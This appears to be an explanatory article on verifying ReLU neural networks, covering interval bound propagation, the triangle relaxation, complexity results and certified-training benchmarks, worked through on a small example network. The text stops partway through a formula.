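# Interval and triangle bounds for verifying ReLU networks, and why richer constraints explode

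## Proving a property for every input in a region

Neural network verification means proving mathematically that a trained network behaves in a stated way on every input from a given set. Interest grew after researchers found that small changes to an image, some invisible to a person, can change a classifier's answer. An early test case was ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) analysed prototype networks for the system and proved, among other properties, that a network never advises "clear of conflict" while an intruder is close and on a collision course.

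One family of verifiers propagates bounds on every neuron from the inputs to the outputs. Loose bounds take little compute but prove fewer properties, and tightening them can make the computation grow exponentially.

### The network and the query

In a feedforward network, each neuron multiplies the values of the previous layer by fixed weights, then adds up the products and a constant called its bias to get its pre-activation. A hidden neuron then applies an activation function, very often the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. ReLU is max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. The output layer returns its pre-activations directly. In the notation of *SoK*, a survey by Li, Xie and Li (2020), a hidden layer maps the previous layer's values z to ReLU(Wz + b), where W holds the weights and b the biases.

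The difficulty of verifying a ReLU network comes entirely from the ReLUs. Without them, each output would be a single weighted sum of the inputs, and the sign of each weight would determine which end of that input's range maximizes the sum and which minimizes it.

*An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduced a verifier named DeepPoly and explained it on a network small enough to work through by hand. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and two outputs. The paper represents each hidden neuron with two variables, one for its value before the ReLU and one for its value after.

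| Layer | Weighted sums | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Input | x1 and x2, each in [−1, 1] | none |
| First hidden | x3 = x1 + x2, x4 = x1 − x2 | x5 = ReLU(x3), x6 = ReLU(x4) |
| Second hidden | x7 = x5 + x6, x8 = x5 − x6 | x9 = ReLU(x7), x10 = ReLU(x8) |
| Output | x11 = x9 + x10 + 1, x12 = x10 | none |

For the input x1 = 1, x2 = 0.5, the first layer gives x5 = 1.5 and x6 = 0.5, the second gives x9 = 2 and x10 = 1, and the outputs are x11 = 4 and x12 = 1.

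The inputs x1 and x2 can be treated as the pixels of a two-pixel image, and the outputs x11 and x12 as scores for two classes, where the network predicts the class with the higher score. The robustness query is then whether x11 exceeds x12 for every pair (x1, x2) in the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1]. Similarly, for a real classifier, each pixel of a given image may move up or down by a small amount, and the query is whether the correct class's score stays above every other score. The permitted images form a box, with one interval per pixel. Li and colleagues restate the query as minimising the correct class's score minus a rival's score over the whole box. If the minimum is positive for every rival, the network is robust on the box.

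In the example, the margin is x11 − x12 = x9 + 1, because x10 cancels. Since x9 is the output of a ReLU, it is never negative, so the margin is always at least 1 and the property is true. The proof is this short only because x10 feeds both outputs with the same weight. In a network with thousands of neurons and weights like 0.031, terms don't cancel so neatly.

Running the network on many inputs does not prove that a property holds for every input in a region. Images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels, and Singh and colleagues point out that allowing just two values per pixel already gives 2^784 images, roughly 10^236. Even testing all of these would miss the values in between, where the worst input may well lie. Attack algorithms search more efficiently, typically by following the gradient of the network's output. A single counterexample refutes the property,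 but the property may still be false even if a thousand attacks find none.

### Sound and complete

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if it decides every query, given enough time. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, give the definitions used in logic, where a sound method proves only true statements and a complete method can prove all of them. Li and colleagues explain completeness through the answer "not verified". A complete verifier returns it only when a violating input exists, while an incomplete one may return it when there is none.

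Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answers "unknown" to every query is sound. Soundness also depends on the arithmetic. Proofs usually treat weights and inputs as exact real numbers, but networks run on rounded floating-point numbers. Singh and colleagues note that two earlier verifiers, including Reluplex, are unsound when rounding is taken into account.

### How hard an exact answer is

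A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and no known algorithm solves any of them in polynomial time. Deciding whether some input in the region violates the property is NP-complete. Katz and colleagues claimed this in 2017, but their proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange repaired in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021).

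One of the gaps was that Katz and colleagues gave no argument that a violating input, the obvious certificate, has a short enough written form. Sälzer and Lange instead used the on/off pattern of the ReLUs as the certificate. Fixing the pattern reduces each ReLU to a linear equation and a linear inequality: either the output equals the pre-activation, which is at least 0, or the output is 0 and the pre-activation is at most 0. This gives a linear program, the task of optimising a linear expression under linear constraints, which algorithms can solve in polynomial time. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2^n patterns. The small example has 16 and an ACAS Xu network, with 300 ReLUs, has 2^300, although Katz and colleagues found that in practice their solver could ignore many of the ReLUs.

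To see why no shortcut is likely, it helps to watch a network encode a logic puzzle. In the puzzle 3-SAT, the player gets a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C" and must choose true or false for each letter so that every clause holds. 3-SAT is NP-complete. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, turns such a list into a network with one input in [0, 1] per letter, where 0 means false and 1 means true, and four ReLUs per clause:

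- Three of the ReLUs handle the three terms of the clause. Each computes ReLU(t − 1/2), where t is the value of the term, and enters the output with weight 2/3, so that a true term adds 1/3.
- The fourth computes ReLU(average of the three terms − 1/3) and enters with weight −1. If k terms are true and k is at least 1, it subtracts (k − 1)/3.

A clause that holds therefore adds exactly 1/3, however many of its terms are true, and a clause that fails adds 0. Soltanalian proves that inputs strictly between 0 and 1 never give a higher output than the best true/false choice. With m clauses, the output reaches m/3 somewhere in the box exactly when the 3-SAT puzzle has a solution. A fast exact verifier could solve 3-SAT quickly by checking whether the output stays below m/3 on the whole box.

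A single violating input disproves robustness, but a proof must cover every input in the region, and no short certificate for that is known in general. The class coNP consists of problems where a "no" answer has a short counterexample that can be checked quickly. Proving robustness is coNP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in that class. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) proves coNP-hardness even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, for any input region that contains an open set.

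Verification is somewhat easier when a network has few inputs. A ReLU network is linear on each of finitely many pieces of its input space (five in the example), and an algorithm can check them all. With d inputs, at most n neurons per hidden layer and ℓ layers counting the output, the running time grows like n^((ℓ−1)d), up to a polynomial factor. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, proved that this brute-force method is essentially optimal, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture that 3-SAT takes exponential time. For a 784-pixel image, the exponent alone makes the method impractical.

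These are all worst-case results. Soltanalian examined whether the hardness depends on exact weight values by adding small Gaussian noise to every weight and bias, and proved that, under a standard complexity assumption, no sound and complete verifier runs in expected polynomial time on the noisy version of every network. The theorem leaves open whether ordinary trained networks are hard to verify, which is the question that matters most to practitioners. Approximate verification is also hard in the worst case. Li and colleagues report that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee to certify even a fixed fraction of the perturbation size that a complete verifier could.

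### Abstract interpretation

A verifier that must finish quickly on every network therefore gives up completeness and keeps soundness. Abstract interpretation is a general method for doing this. In the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, Albarghouthi (2021) credits it to Cousot and Cousot, who published it in 1977 as a way to analyse programs.

Let f be one operation of the network, such as a layer of weighted sums or a layer of ReLUs, and let S be a set of values that can arrive at it. Let f(S) be the set of all f(x) with x in S. Ideally, a computer would start with the input box and apply each operation in turn to the whole set. The result would be the reachable set, which contains exactly the outputs the network can produce on the box. The computer could then check the property on that set.

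This is feasible for the first layer of the example. The square of inputs becomes a diamond of pairs (x3, x4) with corners at (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). The two ReLUs map the diamond onto the triangle of pairs (x5, x6) with corners at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). In larger networks, each layer of ReLUs can split the set further, and the number of pieces to track can grow exponentially.

Abstract interpretation replaces the exact set with a larger one of a simpler shape. The verifier chooses this shape from a fixed family that it can store, called its abstract domain, such as boxes or restricted kinds of polyhedra. It stores each shape as an abstract element a, which is a short description such as a list of numbers. The concretisation function γ maps a to γ(a), the set of all points that a describes. If a consists of the intervals [0, 2] for x5 and [0, 2] for x6, then γ(a) is a square.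 The square covers the triangle, as it must, but it also contains the point (2, 2), which no input produces.

Each operation f needs a companion f#, its abstract transformer, that works on descriptions. The transformer is sound if it loses no reachable value:

f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(f#(a)) for every abstract element a.

The set that the new description represents must contain the result of applying the real operation to every point that *a* represents. It may also contain points that the operation cannot produce from those inputs.

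Composing sound transformers gives another sound transformer. Suppose a second operation g follows f and has a sound transformer g#. Because f# is sound, f(γ(a)) is contained in γ(f#(a)). Applying g to both sets preserves the inclusion, and because g# is sound, the result lies inside γ(g#(f#(a))). A designer can therefore prove one small lemma per type of operation and chain the transformers through a network of any depth. The verifier then checks the property on the final set. If every point in that set satisfies the property, so does every output the network can produce from the input region.

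If some point of the final set violates the property, the property may still hold, because that point may be one of the extras that the simpler shape added rather than a real output. In the example, x11 takes exactly the values from 1 to 5 over the input square, and x12 takes exactly those from 0 to 2. These intervals are as tight as possible, but a verifier that ends with them has a final set that contains x11 = 1 together with x12 = 2. That pair violates the property, even though the true margin is never below 1. A failed proof therefore leaves the question undecided. Refuting the property requires finding an actual input and running the network on it to confirm the violation.

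### Stable and unstable neurons

An abstract domain that can store linear relations rarely loses precision on a weighted sum. Its precision on a ReLU depends on the bounds for the pre-activation. Suppose the verifier has shown that the pre-activation x lies between l and u. If u is at most 0, the output is 0 throughout the region. If l is at least 0, the output equals x throughout. In both cases the neuron is stable, because the ReLU acts as a linear function on the region, and a verifier such as DeepPoly represents it exactly. If l is below 0 and u is above 0, the neuron is unstable. It may be on for some inputs and off for others, and no single linear function describes the ReLU over the whole range from l to u.

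In the example, x3 and x4 each range over [−2, 2], so both first-layer neurons are unstable. The sum x7 = x5 + x6 has no negative terms, so its neuron is stable and x9 = x7. The difference x8 = x5 − x6 equals 2 at the input (1, 1) and −2 at (1, −1), so the last hidden neuron is also unstable. Whether a verifier classifies a neuron as stable also depends on the bounds it computes. With a loose lower bound of −1 for x7, it would have to treat a stable neuron as unstable and would lose precision unnecessarily.

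### The true maximum of x7

The exact maximum of x7 over the input square is within reach by hand, since x7 = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) involves only two ReLUs and so four on/off patterns:

- With both on, x7 = (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1, which is at most 2.
- With only the first on, x7 = x1 + x2, again at most 2.
- With only the second on, x7 = x1 − x2, at most 2.
- With both off, x7 = 0.

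The value 2 occurs along the whole edge x1 = 1, for instance at (1, 0), so the true maximum of x7 is 2. Both x5 and x6 can reach 2, but x5 does so only at the input (1, 1) and x6 only at (1, −1), and in each case the other is 0. Any sound upper bound on x7 must be at least 2, and the further a method's bound is above 2, the more of this trade-off between x5 and x6 the method has lost.

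## Interval bounds: one number below and one above

The simplest abstract domain for a network keeps two numbers per neuron, a lower bound l and an upper bound u. The intervals of one layer form a box with one dimension per neuron. The verifier starts from the input box and computes a new box for each layer in turn. Machine learning researchers call this method interval bound propagation, or IBP.

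### The two rules

Take a neuron y = 3p − 2q + 1, with p in [0, 1] and q in [0, 2]. It is largest when p is at its upper end and q at its lower end, which gives 4, and smallest in the opposite case, which gives −3. A positive weight therefore carries an input's upper bound to the upper bound of the sum, and a negative weight carries the lower bound there. For a whole layer Wz + b, let W⁺ be the matrix W with its negative weights set to 0, and W⁻ the matrix with its positive weights set to 0. The rule, as *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) states it, is:

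- new lower bound = W⁺l + W⁻u + b
- new upper bound = W⁺u + W⁻l + b

*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham et al., 2018) uses an equivalent form that needs two matrix multiplications instead of four. This form represents each interval by its centre μ = (l + u)/2 and its radius r = (u − l)/2. The new centre is Wμ + b and the new radius is |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. For y, the centre is 0.5 and the radius is 3.5, which again gives [−3, 4].

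The rule for a ReLU is to apply it to both ends, so [l, u] becomes [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. Since the ReLU never decreases, its smallest output comes from its smallest input and its largest from its largest. For a single neuron the rule is exact, even if the neuron is unstable: when the pre-activation takes every value in [−2, 2], the output takes every value in [0, 2] and no others. (The same l and u fix the corners of the tighter triangle relaxation, so verifiers that go beyond intervals still depend on them.)

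The whole computation costs about as much as running the network twice.

### Where the precision goes

The rule for weighted sums is also exact if the inputs to the sum vary independently. In a network they usually don't, because all the neurons of a layer depend on the same network inputs, and a box can't represent this dependence. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) gives a simple example. For x in [0, 1], x − x is always 0, but interval arithmetic computes [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1].

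The same thing happens in the example network:

| Quantity | Interval bound | True range |
|---|---|---|
| x3, x4 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| x5, x6 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x7 and x9 | [0, 4] | [0, 2] |
| x8 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| x10 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x11 | [1, 7] | [1, 5] |
| x12 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x11 − x12 | [−1, 7] | [1, 3] |

The interval bounds are exact for every variable up to and including x5 and x6. The upper bound for x7 = x5 + x6 is 2 + 2 = 4, but x7 never reaches 4 because no input makes both x5 and x6 equal 2.

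The proof of robustness fails in the last row, where the lower bound of −1 comes from pairing x11 = 1 with x12 = 2. These values can't occur together, because x11 = 1 requires x10 = 0 and x12 = 2 requires x10 = 2. Interval arithmetic still pairs them because it treats x10 as if it could take two values at the same time.

An easy repair in this case is to merge the query with the last layer before computing any bounds there, as Gowal and colleagues do. Then x10 cancels, so the margin is x9 + 1 and its interval is [1, 5], which proves the property. Merging works here because only weighted sums lie between x10 and the query. It does not help with a query such as "x7 stays below 3", which is true but can't be proved with an upper bound of 4. There the lost relation is between x5 and x6, and their ReLUs lie between x7 and the inputs.

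Interval propagation loses precision even without ReLUs. If the first hidden layer had none, x7 would be x3 + x4 = 2·x1, with a true range of [−2, 2], but layer-by-layer intervals would give [−4, 4]. With two weight matrices W1 and W2 in a row, the true radius is |W2W1|r, while interval propagation computes |W2||W1|r. The positive and negative paths from x2 to x7 cancel in W2W1, but they can't cancel in |W2||W1| because every weight has been replaced by its absolute value.

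This is also why the intervals widen with depth. Suppose each neuron has 100 inputs with weights of ±0.1, half of each sign, and each input to the first layer ranges over [−1, 1]. The pre-activation has a radius of 100 × 0.1 = 10. The ReLU cuts off the negative half, which leaves a radius of 5. Each later layer also multiplies the radius by 5, so after five layers it is 5⁵ = 3125. Real weights are less regular, but an interval that wide on a class score is useless for verification.

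How much precision intervals lose depends on both the function and how the network computes it. For example, a network can clip a number to the range from 0 to 1 as ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) or as 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)). For x in [0, 2], interval arithmetic gives [−1, 2] for the first version and exactly [0, 1] for the second. The second is a special case of a step function that *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) uses as a building block. Its inner ReLU cuts off everything below 0 and its outer ReLU everything above 1, so the intervals don't grow wider than the true range.

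### Training a network to fit its verifier

If some weights suit interval arithmetic better than others, training can look for them. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the network scores the training images. Gowal and colleagues add a second loss, computed from worst-case scores, which are the lower bound for the correct class and the upper bound for every other class. In the example, the worst-case scores would be 1 for the correct class and 2 for its rival. Training would change the weights until the intervals no longer overlapped.

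This is hard to do at the full perturbation size from the start, because an untrained network's intervals are so wide. Gowal and colleagues begin with a perturbation of size 0 and slowly raise it to the target, while shifting weight from the ordinary loss to the worst-case loss. They report that the slow increase is necessary.

They measured verified error, the share of test images that the network misclassifies or that the verifier cannot prove robust. For each network they computed it once with intervals alone and once with an exact solver, which had ten minutes per image and fell back on a linear program if it ran out of time. On MNIST, with each pixel free to move by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, intervals gave 8.21% and the solver 8.05%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the figures were 68.44% and 67.96% at a perturbation of 8/255. The gap was wider at 2/255,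 with 55.88% for intervals and 49.98% for the solver. For networks trained this way, intervals therefore came close to the solver on MNIST and at the larger CIFAR-10 perturbation.

Training was also fast. On a small MNIST network, one pass over the data took 3.5 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training and two minutes for a method by Wong and colleagues that used tighter bounds.

IBP training reduces accuracy. On a reduced version of ImageNet with 1000 classes, the IBP-trained network misclassified 84.04% of the unperturbed images, compared with 48.84% for an ordinarily trained one. Its verified error was 93.87%, which is lower than the 99.9% expected from guessing but still too high to be of much practical use.

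A network can also be robust in practice even when a verifier fails to prove it. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) describes a CIFAR-10 network trained on attacked images, a standard defence called adversarial training. At 2/255, the network classified 72.41% of test images correctly under a strong suite of attacks. But a state-of-the-art complete verifier, given 1000 seconds per image, did not prove robustness for any of the first ten images.

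### What interval-friendly networks can compute

Despite the accuracy cost, networks with tight intervals can in principle classify well, as Baader and colleagues proved in 2019. They showed that for every continuous function f on a bounded, closed region and every tolerance δ > 0, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds lie within δ of the true minimum and maximum of f on every box in the region.

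The proof cuts f into thin horizontal slices and builds a small network for each. Each network's output stays between 0 and the thickness of its slice, even under interval arithmetic, so no slice can contribute more error than its thickness. At most four slices contribute any error. The theorem shows that a suitable network exists but gives no method for training it, and the paper leaves open how large the network must be.

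Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. They place three points on a line, with neighbouring points in different classes, and surround each with a region that touches the next. They show that interval analysis cannot prove any ReLU network correct on every interval inside these regions, including those arbitrarily close to a border.

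The two theorems are compatible because the second allows no tolerance. A continuous score that is positive in one region and negative in the next must be 0 at the border. As an interval approaches the border, the smallest true score on it approaches 0, and then even a tiny error in the bound gives the wrong sign. The absolute value |x| shows the same difficulty. Written as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), it gets the interval [0, 2] on [−1, 1] instead of [0, 1], and Mirman and colleagues proved that no other ReLU network makes the interval bounds of |x| exact on every interval. (Tighter single-neuron relaxations can manage |x|, though they fail on simple functions of two variables.)

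Mirman and colleagues seem to overstate their result when they offer it as an explanation for the poor accuracy of certified networks. If the regions of different classes have any gap between them, a continuous function can equal 1 on one class and −1 on the other, and the 2019 theorem with δ = 1/2 gives a network that intervals can verify on all of these regions. The impossibility then no longer holds, at least for networks of unlimited size.

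Their result for networks with one hidden layer is harder to avoid, since it holds even when there are gaps between the regions to be verified. The points lie in a row, 2 apart, with alternating classes, and interval arithmetic must prove the network correct within a radius α of each point, where α is at most 1. This is impossible for any network with one hidden layer once there are ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 points, which is nine points when α = 1/2. The score has to rise and fall between neighbouring points, and each turn needs another ReLU. In a single layer, a ReLU that switches on as x increases stays on for all larger x, so steep slopes accumulate towards the ends of the row. These slopes cancel in the true function, but interval arithmetic adds their absolute values.

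### Why tighter bounds trained worse networks

In most experiments, training with a tighter relaxation has produced worse certified networks. Jovanović and colleagues (2022) investigated why, and Baader and colleagues summarise their answer in the 2023 paper. For training to work well, the bound on the loss should change without jumps as the weights change, and it should not be too sensitive to them. Among the relaxations Jovanović and colleagues studied, only intervals had both properties. A tight bound can still be excellent for verifying a network after training. Whether better optimisation methods would let tighter relaxations produce better certified networks than intervals is an open question.

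Since then, researchers have improved on plain IBP mainly by making the training loss less pessimistic. SABR, by Müller and colleagues, propagates a smaller box centred near an attack found inside the full box. MTL-IBP, by De Palma and colleagues, takes a weighted average of the IBP loss and the loss on an attacked image. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, replaces the attacked-image loss with a term that trains the network to imitate an adversarially trained teacher. These losses no longer bound the worst case during training, but the final guarantee remains sound because a separate verifier checks the finished network.

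Melis and colleagues compare the methods on standard accuracy and on certified accuracy, the share of images for which the verifier proves the correct answer. Each cell gives standard accuracy first and certified accuracy second, in per cent:

| Benchmark and perturbation | Plain IBP | MTL-IBP | AD-CERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.54 / 93.80 | 98.74 / 93.90 | 98.85 / 93.98 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.49 / 55.99 | 78.82 / 64.41 | 79.21 / 65.08 |
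| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 53.69 / 35.84 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 26.77 / 19.82 | 35.97 / 27.73 | 40.06 / 28.19 |

The newer methods clearly help at small perturbations, but at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 they have barely raised certified accuracy above the 32.04% reached in the 2018 experiments. The best result that Melis and colleagues list at 8/255 is 40.39%, from SortNet, which does not use ReLUs and limits by design how fast its output can change.

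Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, suspected that careless tuning had distorted such comparisons. They tuned each method with the same automated search, using 300 training runs per benchmark, and compared the whole range of trade-offs between standard and certified accuracy. At 8/255, well-tuned plain IBP was among the best methods for users who put standard accuracy first, and all the methods differed only modestly. They conclude that progress at larger perturbations has stalled.

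Kaulen and colleagues also found that researchers commonly tune their settings on the test images, which makes the published figures too high. When they chose settings on separate images instead, every method they tried on CIFAR-10 did worse. Their examples of the practice include the 2025 benchmark by Mao and colleagues, which is the source of the plain IBP and MTL-IBP columns above. A lead of half a percentage point in that table is therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

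## The triangle relaxation of a ReLU

An interval bound gives the ranges of a ReLU's input x and output y, but not the relation between them. For x in [−2, 2], it gives y in [0, 2]. These ranges allow the pair x = −2, y = 2, although the ReLU returns 0 at −2. The triangle relaxation uses three linear inequalities to rule out this pair and many others.

### The three inequalities

An unstable neuron (l < 0 < u) has pre-activation x and output y = max(0, x). The graph of y against x is flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0), then rises to (u, u).

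A maximum is at least as large as each of the numbers it compares, which gives two lower bounds:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ x

The upper bound is the straight line that joins the two ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). This line rises by u over a distance of u − l, so its inequality is:

- y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l)

The graph never rises above the line. For x between l and 0, y is 0 and the right-hand side is at least 0. For x between 0 and u, y equals x, and the right-hand side exceeds x by −l(u − x)/(u − l), which is at least 0 because l is negative.

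The inequalities together describe a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). They imply that x lies in [l, u], since the upper line falls below 0 to the left of l and below x to the right of u.

A stable neuron needs no relaxation, since y = 0 or y = x is exact. Applying the unstable formula to such a neuron can make the verifier unsound. For x in [1, 3], the formula gives y ≤ 3(x − 1)/2, which is 0 at x = 1, where the true output is 1. Verifiers therefore check the signs of l and u first. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) treats always-off, always-on and unstable neurons separately. Recent work such as *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) still uses the line through (l, 0) and (u, u) as the upper bound.

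### Why no smaller convex set works

A set is convex if it contains the straight segment between any two of its points. The convex hull of a shape is the smallest convex set that contains it. The graph of an unstable ReLU is not convex, because it bends at 0. For l = −2 and u = 2, the midpoint between the graph's two ends is (0, 1), but the ReLU returns 0 at 0. Any verifier that works with a convex set, as linear programming requires, must therefore allow some input-output pairs that the ReLU cannot produce. The triangle is the convex hull of the graph, so it contains as few of these pairs as a convex set can.

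Half of the proof is already done. The triangle is convex and contains the graph, so it contains the hull. For the other half, take any point (x, y) in the triangle and write it as a weighted average of the corners:

- (u, u) gets the weight y/u.
- (l, 0) gets the weight (y − x)/(−l).
- (0, 0) gets whatever remains, so that the weights add up to 1.

These weights average to (x, y), and each of the three inequalities ensures that a different weight is nonnegative. The weight of (u, u) is nonnegative exactly when y ≥ 0, the weight of (l, 0) when y ≥ x, and the weight of (0, 0) when y/u + (y − x)/(−l) ≤ 1. Multiplying the last inequality by −l·u and rearranging gives the upper bound on y. All three corners lie on the graph, so every convex set that contains the graph also contains their weighted averages, which fill the triangle.

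Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, gives a shorter geometric proof, in which the two lower bounds describe the wedge above the bent graph and the upper line cuts it down to the triangle. He also shows that the triangle follows from an exact description of the ReLU. This description adds a switch δ, which is 0 when the neuron is off and 1 when it is on, and requires:

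- y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x
- y ≤ u·δ
- y ≤ x − l(1 − δ)

With δ = 0 the constraints force y = 0, and with δ = 1 they force y = x. Requiring δ to be 0 or 1 brings back the exponential search over on/off patterns. If δ may take any value between 0 and 1, the problem becomes a linear program, and the pairs (x, y) that satisfy the constraints for some δ form exactly the triangle. For example, with l = −2 and u = 2, setting δ = 1/2 allows the point (0, 1), which lies on the upper line.

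### How large the triangle is

The triangle's flat side has length −l and its opposite corner lies at height u, so its area is −l·u/2. The gap between the true output and the upper line at a given x measures the error more directly. This gap is 0 at both ends of the interval and largest at x = 0, where it equals −l·u/(u − l).

This largest gap is smaller than both −l and u. The relaxation therefore loses little precision when a neuron's interval barely crosses 0, however far the interval extends on the other side. For x in [−0.1, 10], the upper line is at most 0.1 above the true output.

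For l = −2 and u = 2, which are the bounds of x3 and x4 in the example network, the upper bound is y ≤ x/2 + 1. The area is 2 and the largest gap is 1. For l = −1 and u = 3, it is y ≤ 3(x + 1)/4, with an area of 1.5 and a largest gap of 0.75. Both intervals have width 4, but the symmetric one gives the larger triangle. The table adds some tighter intervals:

| Interval for x | Upper bound on y | Area | Largest gap |
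|---|---|---|---|
| [−2, 2] | x/2 + 1 | 2 | 1 |
| [−1, 3] | 3(x + 1)/4 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| [−1, 2] | 2(x + 1)/3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| [−1, 1] | (x + 1)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| [0, 2] | x (stable) | 0 | 0 |

Raising l or lowering u gives a triangle inside the old one, because the new triangle is the convex hull of a shorter piece of the same graph. With u fixed, the area is proportional to −l, so raising l from −2 to −1 halves it.

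### How errors grow from layer to layer

The triangle's size depends on bounds that the verifier computes from earlier layers. If those bounds are loose, the triangle is larger than necessary, and the extra points it contains loosen the bounds for later layers.

The example network shows the effect after one more step. The triangles for x5 and x6 give x5 ≤ x3/2 + 1 and x6 ≤ x4/2 + 1. Adding these, and using x3 + x4 = 2·x1, gives x7 ≤ x1 + 2, which is at most 3. Interval bounds gave 4, and the true maximum is 2. Now suppose the network had another ReLU with pre-activation x7 − 2.5. Since x7 is never negative, the lower bound is −2.5 in every case, but the upper bound depends on the method:

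| Upper bound on x7 | Interval for x7 − 2.5 | Area of the new triangle | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, from intervals | [−2.5, 1.5] | 1.875 | 0.94 |
| 3, from triangles | [−2.5, 0.5] | 0.625 | 0.42 |
| 2, the true maximum | [−2.5, −0.5] | none (stable) | 0 |

The new neuron is off for every input, but with either of the looser bounds the verifier has to allow outputs above 0.

### Where the relaxation comes from

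*Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) introduced the three inequalities to speed up an exact verifier. The verifier searched through on/off patterns, and before each new choice it used a linear program to check whether any violation was still possible. If the relaxed constraints had no solution, neither did the exact ones, so the verifier could discard every pattern that extended the current choices.

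Ehlers obtained his initial l and u by interval arithmetic and then tightened them. For each neuron, he used the linear program to find the smallest and largest values that the relaxed network allowed, built smaller triangles from these new bounds, and repeated the process if it was worth the time. He also added the constraint that the input must violate the property. The bounds then need to hold only for violating inputs, so they can be tighter than bounds for the whole region.

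Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, started from the same triangle, which they credit to Ehlers, but computed l and u differently. Solving a linear program for every image and every rival class would have been too slow for training, so they used duality, which played no part in deriving the triangle, to compute bounds faster. Every linear program has a companion problem, called its dual, and any valid solution of the dual of a minimisation gives a guaranteed lower bound on the minimum. For a ReLU network, they could compute such a solution with one backward pass through a slightly modified copy of the network. They applied this method layer by layer to obtain l and u, and then once more to bound the class scores.

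The results depended heavily on training. On MNIST with a perturbation of 0.1, the guaranteed error for an ordinarily trained network was 100%, so the bounds proved nothing, while an attack produced an error of 81.68%. For a network that Wong and Kolter trained to reduce the bound, the guaranteed error was 5.82% and the same attack produced an error of 4.11%. The triangle can therefore give useful guarantees, at least for networks trained to reduce the bound.

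### One ReLU, one layer, one network

Papers often call the triangle "optimal" or "the tightest relaxation". This is true for one ReLU when the relaxation uses only the fact that x lies in [l, u]. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) stress that they mean optimal for a single nonlinear step, not for the whole verification problem.

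One triangle per neuron is still the best convex description of a whole layer when the pre-activations are known only to lie in a box, as Salman and colleagues prove. Each pre-activation can then vary independently, so no valid constraint linking two neurons could tighten this description.

But the pre-activations of a real network rarely fill their box. In the example, the pairs (x3, x4) form a diamond inside the square [−2, 2] × [−2, 2], where x5 + x6 never exceeds 2. Weighted averages of such points also satisfy x5 + x6 ≤ 2, so the hull of the layer over the diamond does too. The separate triangles allow a sum of 3 at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, because both pre-activations are 1 there and x5 and x6 can each reach 1.5.

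The triangle also loses information about a single neuron when the verifier knows the range of each input to the weighted sum. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018) illustrates this with the neuron ReLU(p + q − 1.5), where p and q lie in [0, 1]. The pre-activation ranges over [−1.5, 0.5]. At p = 1, q = 0, it is −0.5, and the triangle allows an output of up to 0.25. The convex hull of all triples (p, q, output) allows only the true output of 0 there, because (1, 0) is a corner of the input square and cannot be an average of other inputs.

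At p = q = 0.5 the pre-activation is also −0.5, but an output of 0.25 belongs to the hull because it is the average of the outputs at (0, 0) and (1, 1). The triangle gives the same bounds at both points because it depends only on the pre-activation. The error can grow with the number of inputs. If n is even and the neuron adds up n inputs from [−1, 1], the triangle's upper bound is n/2 too high at a corner where half the inputs are 1 and half are −1. The neuron x5 = ReLU(x1 + x2) is the case n = 2. At x1 = 1, x2 = −1, the triangle allows x5 = 1, although the true value is 0.

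Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, worked out the full convex hull of a ReLU together with its weighted sum when the inputs lie in a box. For x5, their formula replaces the triangle's upper bound with two:

- x5 ≤ 1 + x1
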